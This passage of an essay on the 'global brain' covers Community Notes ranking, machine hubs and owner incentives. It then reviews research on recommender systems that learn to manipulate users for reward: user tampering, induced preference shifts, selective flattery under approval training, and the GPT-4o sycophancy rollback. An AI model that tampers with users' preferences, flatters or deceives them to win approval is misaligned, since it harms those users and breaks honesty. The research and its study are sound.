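$$0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.5 + i_n - f_n = 0$$

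which gives $f_n = 0.5$ and $i_n = 0$. The note has 90 per cent approval and a score of zero, because the raters' viewpoints explain all of it. If 80 per cent of each camp finds another note helpful, then $f_n = 0$ and $i_n = 0.3$. The old threshold would have published the first note and rejected the second, whereas the new rule prefers the second. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) describes the same pattern in general terms: a divisive note gets a large viewpoint term and a low score, and a note that appeals to both sides gets the reverse.

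The full calculation also penalises large values, and penalises $i_n$ more heavily than the viewpoint terms, so it counts a note as helpful mainly where viewpoint doesn't explain the ratings. X applies further filters before publishing a note.

A simpler method gives the same order in this example. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which reports a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes a way to rank statements by their approval in the group that likes them least. The first note would get 0 per cent and the second 80 per cent. The method is easier to explain to the people concerned, but someone must first sort them into groups.

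Both methods come closer than a market to serving everyone, because a large camp cannot simply outvote a small one. Community Notes also steers people fairly respectfully, since a note gives readers information they can weigh. It puts some pressure on people who post, too. In a study described by the University of Rochester, researchers compared 264,600 posts whose notes fell just above or just below the cutoff for publication. Authors were 32 per cent more likely to delete a post if the public could see its note.

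But opponents agree on fairly little. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes and found that X had published 10.85 per cent of them. Among the roughly one-fifth of notes they sorted into topics by keyword, X had published 27.2 per cent of those on scams and fraud, but only 7.4 per cent of those on elections and 6.7 per cent of those on immigration. People on both sides can see that a fake giveaway is a fraud. A network that acted only when opponents agreed in this way would have few goals and would do nothing on most political questions. That may be right for a fact-checker, but a network that has to plan roads or ration medicines cannot always wait for opponents to agree.

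The designers must also choose which disagreements count. X's basic model places everyone on a single line, which Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as running from political left to right. Adding a second line to their own model cut its errors in predicting unseen ratings by 6 per cent, while a third barely reduced them further. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. This interpretation is plausible but less certain than the line's existence.

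They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right. X had published 71.5 per cent of the notes that also caused little division on the second line, but 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. Adding a second line to the model would not necessarily get the rejected notes published, because their helpfulness score stays low in the two-line version, and some of them may just be poor notes. But the one-line model leaves out the fact that people at one end of the second line find them helpful. Someone has to decide whether agreement between left and right is enough, or whether people who trust institutions and people who distrust them must agree as well. The ratings cannot settle this, because it depends on what the system is for.

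"Everyone" is in practice a fairly small and uneven group. Andreou and Sirivianos measured how unequally people share the work of rating notes and found a Gini coefficient of 0.718, on a scale where 0 means all raters contribute equally and a value close to 1 means one person does nearly everything. Note authors favour their own side, and 71.2 per cent of notes fall in their author's camp, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Only 1,921 of 2.33 million notes are in Greek, and a typical Greek note gets 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall. After a correction for the number of ratings, X publishes Greek notes about as often as others, so the main shortage is of raters. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite a simulation by Truong and colleagues in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared.

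Community Notes selects corrections, but it does not choose which posts people see. Some researchers have proposed similar rules for recommender systems, which do. Those rules would have to do more than mix the two sides' posts together, because *Bridging Systems* (2023) cites research suggesting that relations may get worse when people see posts from the other side indiscriminately.

### The machines with the most links

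Members of a network who start out as equals may not stay equal as it grows. In *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain*, a paper for the 2001 workshop, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued that machines would come to have more influence than people over the network's values. His argument begins with the number of steps between one member and another.

If each member has $k$ links, a message can reach at most about $k$ others in one step, $k^2$ in two steps and $k^d$ in $d$ steps. To reach all $N$ members, $k^d$ has to be at least $N$, so the average distance $d$ is at least about

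$$d \approx \frac{\log N}{\log k}$$

Hibbard estimated that a person can know about 200 others well. With 8 billion people and 200 links each, the formula gives a distance of 4.3 steps. A person can reach at most $200^4$, or 1.6 billion, people in four steps, and reaching the rest takes a fifth. Real distances are longer because friends tend to have friends in common. Hibbard used a popular estimate of 6.

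He compared this with brains. From mice to whales, the number of connections per nerve cell rises with the number of cells, in such a way that the average distance stays at about 2.6. He explained this by the needs of learning: a signal that something went well or badly has to reach a nerve cell while the cause is still present. If a global brain has to learn in the same way, its distances must stay short too. To bring the average down to 2.6, each of 8 billion people would need

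$$(8 \times 10^9)^{1/2.6} \approx 6{,}400$$

links. Nobody can keep up 6,400 close relationships, since people can follow only one or two conversations at a time. So the best-connected members of a large global brain must be machines, which can talk to everybody at once.

The formula applies to networks in which everyone has roughly the same number of links. Linking everyone to one machine keeps the paths between people short with far fewer links, because any two people are then two steps apart.

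| Arrangement of 8 billion people | Links per person | Average distance | Total links |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know 200 others each | 200 | at least 4.3 | 800 billion |
| People know 6,400 others each | 6,400 | at least 2.6 | 26 trillion |
| Everyone is linked only to one machine | 1 | 2.0 | 8 billion |

This makes the case for hubs (nodes with far more links than most others) stronger than Hibbard's calculation does. A hub is useful even to people who could manage more links, because it saves them the effort of doing so.

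The claim that a global brain *must* have such short distances is weaker. Hibbard considered the objection that people, unlike nerve cells, have memories and can connect a late result with an earlier action. He replied that human memory is finite, while distances in a network grow without limit as the network does. They do, but very slowly. With 200 links per person, multiplying the population by ten raises the formula's result from 4.3 to 4.7. People also learn from results that arrive months later, as companies do from their annual accounts. The figure of 2.6 describes mammals' brains, and there is no particular reason a society must match it.

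Hibbard also predicted that intelligent servers would tend towards monopoly. He based this on Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value rises with the square of its number of users. If one server has 60 per cent of the users and its rival has 40, the larger is worth more than twice as much (3,600 to 1,600), so newcomers will prefer it. He suspected that most people would use just one server because they would form a close personal relationship with it.

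By late 2026, this monopoly had not emerged. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all offer AI assistants, and people can use more than one. Under Metcalfe's law, every possible pair of users adds value, which fits a telephone network better than an assistant. A person who asks for help with a tax form gains nothing directly from her neighbour using the same software. Two people who consult the same assistant are not usually two steps apart in Hibbard's sense, because it does not introduce them or pass messages between them.

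Short distances would not require a monopoly anyway. Suppose five assistants of equal size could pass messages to one another. Two people would share an assistant one time in five and be two steps apart, and otherwise they would be three steps apart. The average would be

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 3 = 2.8$$

which is close to the figure for a brain.

A hub's size gives it influence over the network's values mainly if the hub also selects what people see or judges what they do. Hibbard supposes that large machines will have this influence because of their size, but a telephone exchange connects everyone in a city and has no effect on what they think worth saying. A search engine selects when it puts one page above another, and an assistant judges when it praises one draft of a letter and criticises the next. Hibbard describes values as whatever defines positive and negative feedback in learning,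 and a machine that hundreds of millions of people consult for such feedback has a good chance of changing what they aim for.

Hibbard points out that such a machine's standards need not come from evolution, as ours do, because people can design them. He saw this as a great opportunity to build machines that had no selfish values and promoted human happiness, so that people could enjoy the benefits of a closely connected network while pursuing their own interests. But unselfish machines could still manipulate people. Asimov's Machines have no selfish goals, yet they deceive people for the good of humanity. Hibbard's machines would also need a rule about the means they may use to make people happy.

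### The companies and governments that own them

Hibbard warned that corporations and governments would have motives to build intelligent machines with selfish values. He thought this very dangerous and wanted the Global Brain Group to resist it by educating the public. Goertzel similarly feared that the most profitable web mind might not be the sanest one. He expected a feedback in which a saner web mind would make humanity saner and greed less likely to take control. The feedback can also run in reverse, with a less sane web mind making humanity less sane and greed more likely to take control.

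The interests of an assistant's owner can conflict with those of a customer. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a hotel. The hotel that suits her best pays the assistant's owner \$5 for a booking, and one that suits her slightly less well pays \$20. If she books whichever hotel is listed first, the owner earns \$15 more by listing the less suitable one first. Over a million bookings that is \$15 million, and the owner has a reason to refrain only if bad advice would lose it more than that in future business. It will probably lose very little, because travellers are unlikely to notice a small difference in quality. Heylighen had this kind of ranking in mind when he worried about Google and Amazon.

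The owner can get its way by controlling the rules while leaving most decisions to the participants. Community Notes depends on its raters' judgement, but X decides how the system uses that judgement. X's documentation says that the company represents viewpoints on a single line to avoid overfitting (mistaking chance patterns for real ones), and that it expects to add more dimensions as the data grow. The technical reason is reasonable, but X still chooses which disagreements the system can detect. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that in late 2025 X also allowed AI-powered accounts to write notes, which human raters judge in the usual way.

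Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has its own version of Community Notes, but contributors cannot add notes to advertisements, according to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025). The exception covers the posts that earn Meta money. It is hard to believe that a broad range of users would have chosen it, since a false claim in an advertisement can do as much harm as one in an ordinary post. Meta may still have a good reason for the exception, for instance if it checks advertisements separately.

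Owners also differ in how much they let outsiders check. X publishes its algorithm and its ratings. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), Meta and TikTok (whose similar programme is called Footnotes) do not publish comparable data on their contributors. Outsiders' access to X's data still depends on X, which keeps only the newest release of its ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos could no longer retrieve the June 2026 file on which they had based their main results.

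The network as a whole has no owner. Its parts have many owners, who compete with one another, and most of them can profit only if people find their service useful enough to keep using it. An owner's goals therefore usually overlap with its customers' but conflict at particular points, such as the order in which hotels are listed or the treatment of advertisements, and we should expect manipulation to concentrate there. A government that runs a hub may have less need to please its users, because it can fund the hub from taxes and forbid the alternatives. P2P Foundation's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain* comes close to saying that a global brain would simply serve its owners when it describes growing connectivity as driven principally by corporations that seek to turn human life into commodities. That claim is too sweeping for a network that also includes Wikipedia,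 which Heylighen regards as a shining example of openness.

### Outcomes that nobody chose

Competition between owners can also produce results that none of them wants. Suppose two services have 50 million users each. If only one starts sending hourly alerts, it takes 10 million users from the other. If both send them, each service still has 50 million users, but 100 million people get an alert every hour and the owners have to pay for the alerts. Both owners would prefer no alerts, but neither can stop alone without losing 10 million users. As with the coal stoves, everyone ends up worse off even though each party acts sensibly.

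It would be misleading to say that this network pursues anyone's goals. Users do not want the hourly alerts that companies send them, and the owners would be glad to be rid of them. The alerts may well still manipulate people, if they work by exploiting a habit of checking the phone. In that case, each company manipulates its own users for an ordinary business reason, though nobody planned for everyone to get hourly alerts.

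Goertzel gives a gentler example from his own life. As a child in the 1970s he liked going to corner shops to chat with the owners, sometimes without buying anything. When he returned to one of the towns years later, computerised franchises had replaced the shops, and the staff did not want to chat. Conversation had no place in the calculations that determined which shops survived, though presumably no executive had set out to abolish it.

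Heylighen's account of how a global brain would spread relies on the same kind of pressure. He argues that people and groups who take part will gain such an advantage that the others will have to imitate them. This is in tension with his market comparison, because people who join to avoid being left behind may not approve of what the network does. A shopkeeper may sell through an online marketplace she dislikes because her customers have moved there, and they may have moved because the other shopkeepers did.

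In a related discussion on the Principia Cybernetica mailing list, Paulo Garrido considered society as an "autopoietic" organism, one that continually produces and maintains itself. He argued that such an organism must limit the freedom of its components, in this case people, to survive. He thought society should be a tool that enlarges the power and freedom of individuals, and that if it became an organism that did not do this for everyone, people should kill it. Goertzel found the tone somewhat paranoid but the fear natural, and answered that every major change in the social order brings new freedoms and removes old ones.

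Garrido's premise is too strong, because limits on the parts can increase their freedom. Heylighen's example is the rule that everyone must drive on the same side of the road. But a weaker version of the argument does not require society to be an organism. Services that keep their users tend to last longer, so after many years the network will consist largely of services that are good at keeping people, either because they are useful or because they are hard to stop using. The network might then seem to want to keep its members, although nothing in it has that wish.

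Competition without an overall plan has also produced cheap food and better medicines, which gives some support to Stock's favourable view of modern society. When such competition goes wrong, people can sometimes agree on a rule that binds everyone. In the example of the alerts, both owners would have reason to welcome a law against them, since it would save them money without losing them users. Agreement is harder when some of the companies benefit from the current situation, or when they operate in countries with different laws. Heylighen's supranational body would then need the power to overrule some of its members, which would start a new argument about whose goals it served.

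Heylighen says the network would stop if people stopped using it, but that also depends on how much of the work people do. On Community Notes, machines may now write notes, but a note still needs human raters before the public sees it. If X let AI systems rate notes as well, the system could keep publishing corrections after most of its human contributors had left. Readers could still ignore the notes, but human raters would no longer decide which ones appeared.

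## How a system rewarded for clicks or approval can learn to manipulate

Heylighen and Bollen's learning web cannot plan and is not built to increase any quantity, yet it steers the people who use it. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Bollen tested it on the public twice in 1995, for a few weeks each time. *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (Bollen and Heylighen, 1996) reports the results.

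The network contained 150 common English nouns with weak, random links between them. A visitor saw one noun and, below it, the ten words with the strongest links to it, strongest first. She picked the word she associated most closely with the noun, which took her to that word's list, and so on. If none of the words suited her, she could ask for the next ten. Over 600 people took part in each run, and they made about ten moves each on average.

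Three rules changed the links. When a visitor went from word A to word B, the software added 1 to the weight of the link from A to B. If she then went to C, it added 0.5 to the link from A to C, which could create a shortcut. In the second run it also added 0.3 to the return link from B to A. No rule reduced a weight, so a neglected link disappeared when other links overtook it and pushed it out of the top ten.

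The method worked quickly. At the start, the list for "mind" began with "table", "order" and "figure". After visitors had made 600 moves across the whole network, it began with "thought", "idea" and "research".

But the order of the words also affected what people chose. Visitors were more likely to pick the words they read first, and only about one in four asked for another list. If the same share asks again each time, one visitor in 16 sees the words ranked 21 to 30.

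Suppose "mind" links to two words, and that 55 per cent of people would pick one and 45 per cent the other if both were equally easy to see. Suppose also that being on top adds ten percentage points to a word's share. If the less popular word starts on top, it gets 55 per cent of the choices, so its weight grows faster and it stays there. If the more popular word starts on top, it gets 65 per cent and also stays there. Either way, anyone who looked at the clicks would conclude that the order was right. The same kind of loop kept the northern road off the driver's screen.

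Bollen and Heylighen knew about this danger and thought their network had mostly escaped it. The two runs started from different random links and involved different people, yet the groups of related words they produced overlapped by 76 per cent. Bollen and Heylighen credited the shortcut and return rules, which keep bringing in new links that can displace undeserving old ones, but warned that two runs were too few to be sure. A milder distortion occurred in the first run. Almost every path led into one cluster of popular words, and words outside it had few visitors and remained poorly connected.

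The two rules that protected the network also influenced which links visitors chose. At least six of the 20 strongest links in the second run began with bonuses from those rules, and visitors only later started choosing them directly. This is steering, though it is hard to object to when it only affects which noun is linked to "knowledge".

### A program that looks ahead

Bollen and Heylighen pointed out that on the real web, a click shows only that a title looked promising. They suggested withholding the bonus when a reader goes straight back. A company that only counts clicks makes no such correction, and it can train a program to collect as many clicks as possible. The program's effect on its readers then depends a good deal on how far ahead it plans.

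A hypothetical news reader starts in state A, where she clicks on varied news with probability 0.5 and on outrage with probability 0.3. Each outrage item she sees in state A has a 0.2 chance of moving her permanently to state B, where she clicks on outrage with probability 0.9. She visits 20 times.

If the program always shows her varied news, it can expect 20 × 0.5 = 10 clicks. If it always shows her outrage, the chance that she is still in state A at visit $t$ is $0.8^{t-1}$, so the expected number of clicks on that visit is

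$$0.9 - 0.6 \times 0.8^{t-1}$$

Adding up the first $n$ visits gives

$$0.9n - 3(1 - 0.8^n)$$

which is about 15 clicks for 20 visits.

| Visits so far | Clicks if always varied news | Clicks if always outrage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.19 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.32 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 15.03 |

Outrage gets fewer clicks at first but comes out ahead from the sixth visit on. A program that could tell which state she was in would need less time. With four visits left, it would get slightly more clicks by showing one outrage item, then returning to varied news if she had not changed.

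This program can learn to manipulate readers even though its code contains no instruction to do so. It is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices and learns to repeat those that led to more reward, including reward that arrives later. The period over which later rewards count is called the program's horizon. The program only has to pick up the pattern that readers who see a certain kind of item early on click more in the following weeks. It can do this without any concept of a person or an opinion.

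The system serving the reader has changed what she wants, which is called a preference shift. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the change is bad. If we replace outrage with chess problems, every number stays the same, and she may be glad that somebody got her interested in chess.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. A system that adds up his ratings therefore gets a positive total if it shows him three or more. They note that the same numbers could also describe a case where the influence seems desirable.

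They also prove a general result for a simple class of cases, in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can change only from one to the other. If the system's average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that optimizes reward over a long enough period always has an incentive to change the person. The news reader differs from these cases mainly in that her change is a matter of chance.

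### Learning to tamper with the user

An incentive to manipulate affects what a learning program does only if the program can learn to exploit it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested this with simulated readers of political news. By their definition, a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. Without that effect, our news reader would always click on outrage with probability 0.3, and the program would always show her varied news. Any outrage it shows her in state A is therefore tampering.

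Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender showed each user a sequence of 30 articles, choosing each one from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans also assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a probability of 0.75. They based this on studies of social media in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

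The program learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles to a left-wing user, which revealed her leanings. In the second quarter it showed her mainly right-wing articles, although she rarely clicked on them. After that it gave her left-wing articles, which she now clicked on far more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists could not be polarised in this simulation, and the program gave them what they already liked. It also used the strategy on kinds of partisan user that had not appeared in training.

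The program learned which people it could influence and in which direction, and it left the others alone. Selecting people this way is a large part of skilled manipulation.

A much cruder program did about as well. It picked sources at random for the first third of the sequence and then stuck to the source with the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the tampering strategy when a more innocent one earned a similar reward. The comparison is imperfect, because random choices also show partisans some opposing articles and so polarise them a little. But it suggests that a company that knew its system was tampering might be able to give up the tampering without losing much.

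*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a system that predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. It can make them easier to predict by changing their interests, or by driving away those who are hard to predict, which improves the average without changing anyone's mind. The paper describes this as a form of cheating that the designers have failed to rule out, because they told the program what to achieve but not how. The company may not know which method its system is using, because its figures look the same in either case.

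### Short horizons

One remedy is to reward the program only for the next click. This works in the news reader example. Varied news has a 0.5 chance of a click and outrage has 0.3, so the program always shows varied news and the reader doesn't change. The company gives up about five clicks in 20 visits.

The remedy depends on those numbers, though. Suppose that in state A she clicks on outrage with probability 0.6. The short-sighted program now shows her outrage on every visit, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. After ten items, the chance that she has moved to state B is

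$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The program gets no credit for later clicks, so changing her does not increase its reward, but it very probably changes her anyway.

A short horizon can also exclude the delayed harms of influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less next month. A program that optimizes only for today's clicks will always choose it, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. The researchers report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Shortening the horizon therefore removes slow schemes that need several steps and makes others unrewarding, but it encourages tricks that work immediately and cause harm later.

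Krueger and colleagues found a less obvious way for the remedy to fail. They built a small game in which a program repeatedly plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. They rewarded the program only for the present round, so it should not have cooperated, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

They then added an outer loop. They trained copies of the program side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth, slightly varying the training settings. With many copies, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each copy still learned from immediate rewards alone, but those that happened to cooperate scored better when the outer loop compared them, so it duplicated them. Cooperation is harmless here, but it stands for any investment in the future, including changing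 the user.

Many companies probably do something similar without thinking of it as training. If a company tests several versions of its ranking software and keeps whichever performs best over a quarter, it selects for effects that take a quarter to appear. Even if engineers trained every version only to win the next click, the surviving version might be the one that changed its readers most.

In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that the outer loop made predictions accurate sooner and also made users' interests drift faster and further. They had built drift into the simulation by making users more interested in a topic whenever they saw an article on it. The outer loop increased this drift only among programs whose predictions were more than 60 per cent accurate.

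Their own remedy was to keep moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit later from what it had done to its users. This mostly worked in the small game but not in the news simulation. A few failures also occurred with no outer loop. In three out of five runs, one short-sighted learner cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It tended to repeat its last move, so it cooperated most often just after cooperating, when rewards were high anyway, and it wrongly attributed those rewards to its present move.

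### Whose preferences should count

Another option is to keep the long horizon but penalise the program for changing users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They scored each recommender twice, once by the preferences users had at the time of each choice and once by the preferences users had at the start.

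| Recommender | Score by users' current preferences | Score by users' original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long horizon with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon recommender scored best by the standards it had helped to create, but slightly below zero by the standards people had at the start. The short-horizon recommender pushed people in the same direction, but less far. The penalty largely solved the problem, but it lowered the current score by 30 per cent compared with the unpenalised long-horizon recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

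Penalizing all change would be a mistake, since people also change for good reasons. The 2022 penalty therefore compared users' preferences with both their original preferences and those they would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. Neither is obviously the right standard. People didn't live with random feeds before recommender systems, and a system that held users to last year's tastes would poorly serve someone who has slowly come to care about politics.

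In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues looked for a better standard by comparing eight ways to decide whose judgement a system should try to satisfy when that judgement can change. They found a fault in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence is allowed if she approves of it afterwards |
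| The person at the start | Her first wishes become fixed, or pursuing them makes her miserable |
| The person as she would have become without the system | It cannot help her do better than that, and may still push her off course |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | There may be almost nothing left for the system to do |
| The person at the next step only | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
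| One version of her that the designers consider the right one | The designers have to make that choice, and pursuing it may still change her |
| Every version of her, each at least as well off as without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Keeping to a person's original wishes can leave them worse off, though it sounds respectful. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant encourages him, he becomes one, and he finds that he hates it. Judged by his original wishes, the assistant should go on encouraging him for the rest of his life, even though its encouragement has changed him and made him unhappy.

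The last row of the table, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most cautious. It forbids the system to show Bob conspiracy theories, because his original self would object. But it also forbids much that most people would welcome. A teacher who had to satisfy every version of a pupil, including one who doesn't want to learn, could hardly start teaching. Carroll and colleagues conclude only that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of this kind, and that machines may be able to do so too.

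All of this assumes that the designers want only what is good for the user. Who chooses the objective is a separate problem, and commercial pressure is likely to make the incentives worse.

### Training on approval

Clicks are a crude measure of what people want, and asking them might work better. Developers of AI assistants commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to be more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes approval the objective.

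People read an answer before they rate it, so the answer can influence the rating. Carroll and colleagues compare training on approval to the second row of their table, where only the final judgement counts. A model can win approval by being right, but also by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward information, and training rewards all of these in the same way unless the developers take special care. Carroll and colleagues think this training may lead to both sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and deception (giving them a false picture).

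Rewarding a system for approval over a longer period brings back the incentive to change people. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Because its training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, the assistant has learned to soothe her worries about her health, which satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. She ends up eating badly but feeling content, and if asked then, she would give the assistant the highest rating.

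An assistant that could tell its users apart might not need to flatter many of them. Suppose that honest comments on a piece of work win approval 70 per cent of the time. One user in ten loves flattery and approves of it 95 per cent of the time, while the others see through it and approve only half the time. Flattering everybody would bring average approval down to

$$0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.545$$

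so training would discourage it. Flattering only the susceptible tenth would give

$$0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.725$$

which is a little better than honesty, so training would favour it. The developers would find this hard to notice. Average approval has gone up slightly, and nine conversations out of ten are perfectly honest. To find the problem, they would have to look separately at the users who are easiest to influence, who are also the least likely to complain.

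Whether a real assistant learns this depends on whether it can recognise such users from what they write and whether its training includes enough of them. People reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, probably more than by clicking on headlines, so the first condition seems fairly easy to meet.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. This is better evidence than any simulation that a widely used assistant can become sycophantic without its maker intending it. It is not evidence of long-term planning, because a model needs only a very short planning horizon to praise whatever is in front of it. OpenAI could notice the fault partly because the praise was so indiscriminate. A model that flattered selectively, like the one in the example, would have been much harder to catch.

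### Simulated users and real ones

The simulations are all limited because the researchers built in the opportunity for manipulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans made partisans easy to polarise. Carroll and colleagues, in the 2022 study, made users with certain preferences more predictable, and they say they chose this set-up so that a long-horizon program would act on its incentives. These experiments show that an ordinary learning algorithm will often find and use a way of changing people if one exists and increases its reward. They don't measure how often such opportunities exist in the real world, or how much they would increase the reward.

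Real conditions are probably harder for the program. A simulated user is represented by a few numbers and influenced only by the recommender, while real users also talk to friends, change jobs and get bored, which makes it difficult to trace a click in June back to an article in March. Kasirzadeh and Evans also used a simple algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually, because they wanted to know whether tampering was the best strategy. The larger systems that companies use have no such guarantee and may settle on a strategy that doesn't involve tampering. On the other hand, companies have far more data than any of these experiments used, and Kasirzadeh and Evans note that large platforms such as Facebook had already begun to use reinforcement learning.

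Evidence from deployed systems is thinner and mostly concerns short-term effects. Clickbait and sycophancy are well documented, and Carroll and colleagues describe them as consistent with their theory. They are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that people like exciting headlines and kind words and software has learned to supply them. Neither requires a program that changes people now to earn more reward later. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Experiments with people are needed to find out how much ranking and conversation change their opinions.

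Such experiments cannot easily settle whether a program has learned to tamper. Investigators cannot observe preferences directly, so they have to infer them from choices, which the program has also influenced. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering requires a comparison with a world in which recommendations leave people unchanged, and nobody can observe that world. It would also be hard to justify testing a program on real voters to see whether it polarised them.

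Carroll and colleagues propose a way round this. A company could use its records of what people saw and chose to train a model of how their preferences develop, then test a new recommender on the model before releasing it. In their simulation, a model trained on 7,500 short histories predicted users' preferences nearly as well as a method that knew the true rules. Its forecasts were sometimes very inaccurate, but they correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. With real people, the company would have no true rules to check the forecasts against, so it would have to judge the model by how well it predicted people's next choices.

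## How far ranking and conversation change what people think

Experiments on people usually measure how much their moods or opinions change when researchers deliberately alter a feed or a conversation. The results don't show whether a program would learn to tamper with people in this way, but they give a rough idea of how much influence it would have if it did.

In an early and notorious experiment on Facebook, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, reduced either the positive or the negative content in people's news feeds for a week, using a sample of 689,003 people. Those who saw less positive content wrote fewer positive posts and more negative ones, and those who saw less negative content did the opposite.

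The effects were tiny. According to a critique on the sociology website The Society Pages, Kramer and colleagues defended them by converting them into raw numbers, which came to hundreds of thousands of emotional status updates a day. By the same account, Facebook's design, which had no dislike button, did far more than the feed to set the tone of what people wrote. The experiment also measured words, not feelings, and someone whose friends all seem gloomy may keep her good news to herself out of tact. PNAS, which published the study, later printed an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* about whether users had given informed consent and had a chance to opt out.

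Meta later worked with academics on experiments during the 2020 US presidential election. One of the resulting papers, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), studied 23,377 Facebook users who had agreed to take part. For three months, the researchers ranked posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning lower in the treated group's feeds. These sources supplied 36.2 per cent of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7 per cent for the comparison group. The treated users also saw less uncivil language. Yet the researchers found no measurable change on eight measures of attitude, including dislike of the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The academics controlled the analysis, and Meta could not block the results.

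Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that two related experiments also found no change in political attitudes. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds. The other replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first, and people then spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram.

### Two experiments on X

More recent experiments on X did find effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues asked 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds as the pages loaded. They worked without the company's help. *Science* published the final version as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

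A language model scored each political post from zero to eight, with one point for each hostile or antidemocratic attitude it expressed, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. Posts that scored four or more counted as hostile. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven days, it either pushed hostile posts far down the feed or added more of them, about 11 a day on average. The comparison groups kept their usual feeds.

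The day after the experiment ended, the volunteers rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues point out that Americans' feelings towards the other party took about three years to cool by that much.

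The comparison with three years makes the effect sound more certain than it is. The margin of error around the 2.1 degrees runs from 0.15 to 4.06, and the researchers did not check whether the change lasted more than a day. Some effects clearly weakened. Short surveys inside the feed found that extra hostile posts made people about five points angrier on a 100-point scale, but the survey after the experiment found no significant change in emotions.

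The reordering had no statistically significant effect on how much people used X. This suggests that a company could show less hostility without losing much business, though the experiment was too small to settle the question. People shown extra hostile posts reshared 1.07 per cent of what they saw, against 0.52 per cent in the comparison group, and even this doubling was not statistically significant.

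Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand.

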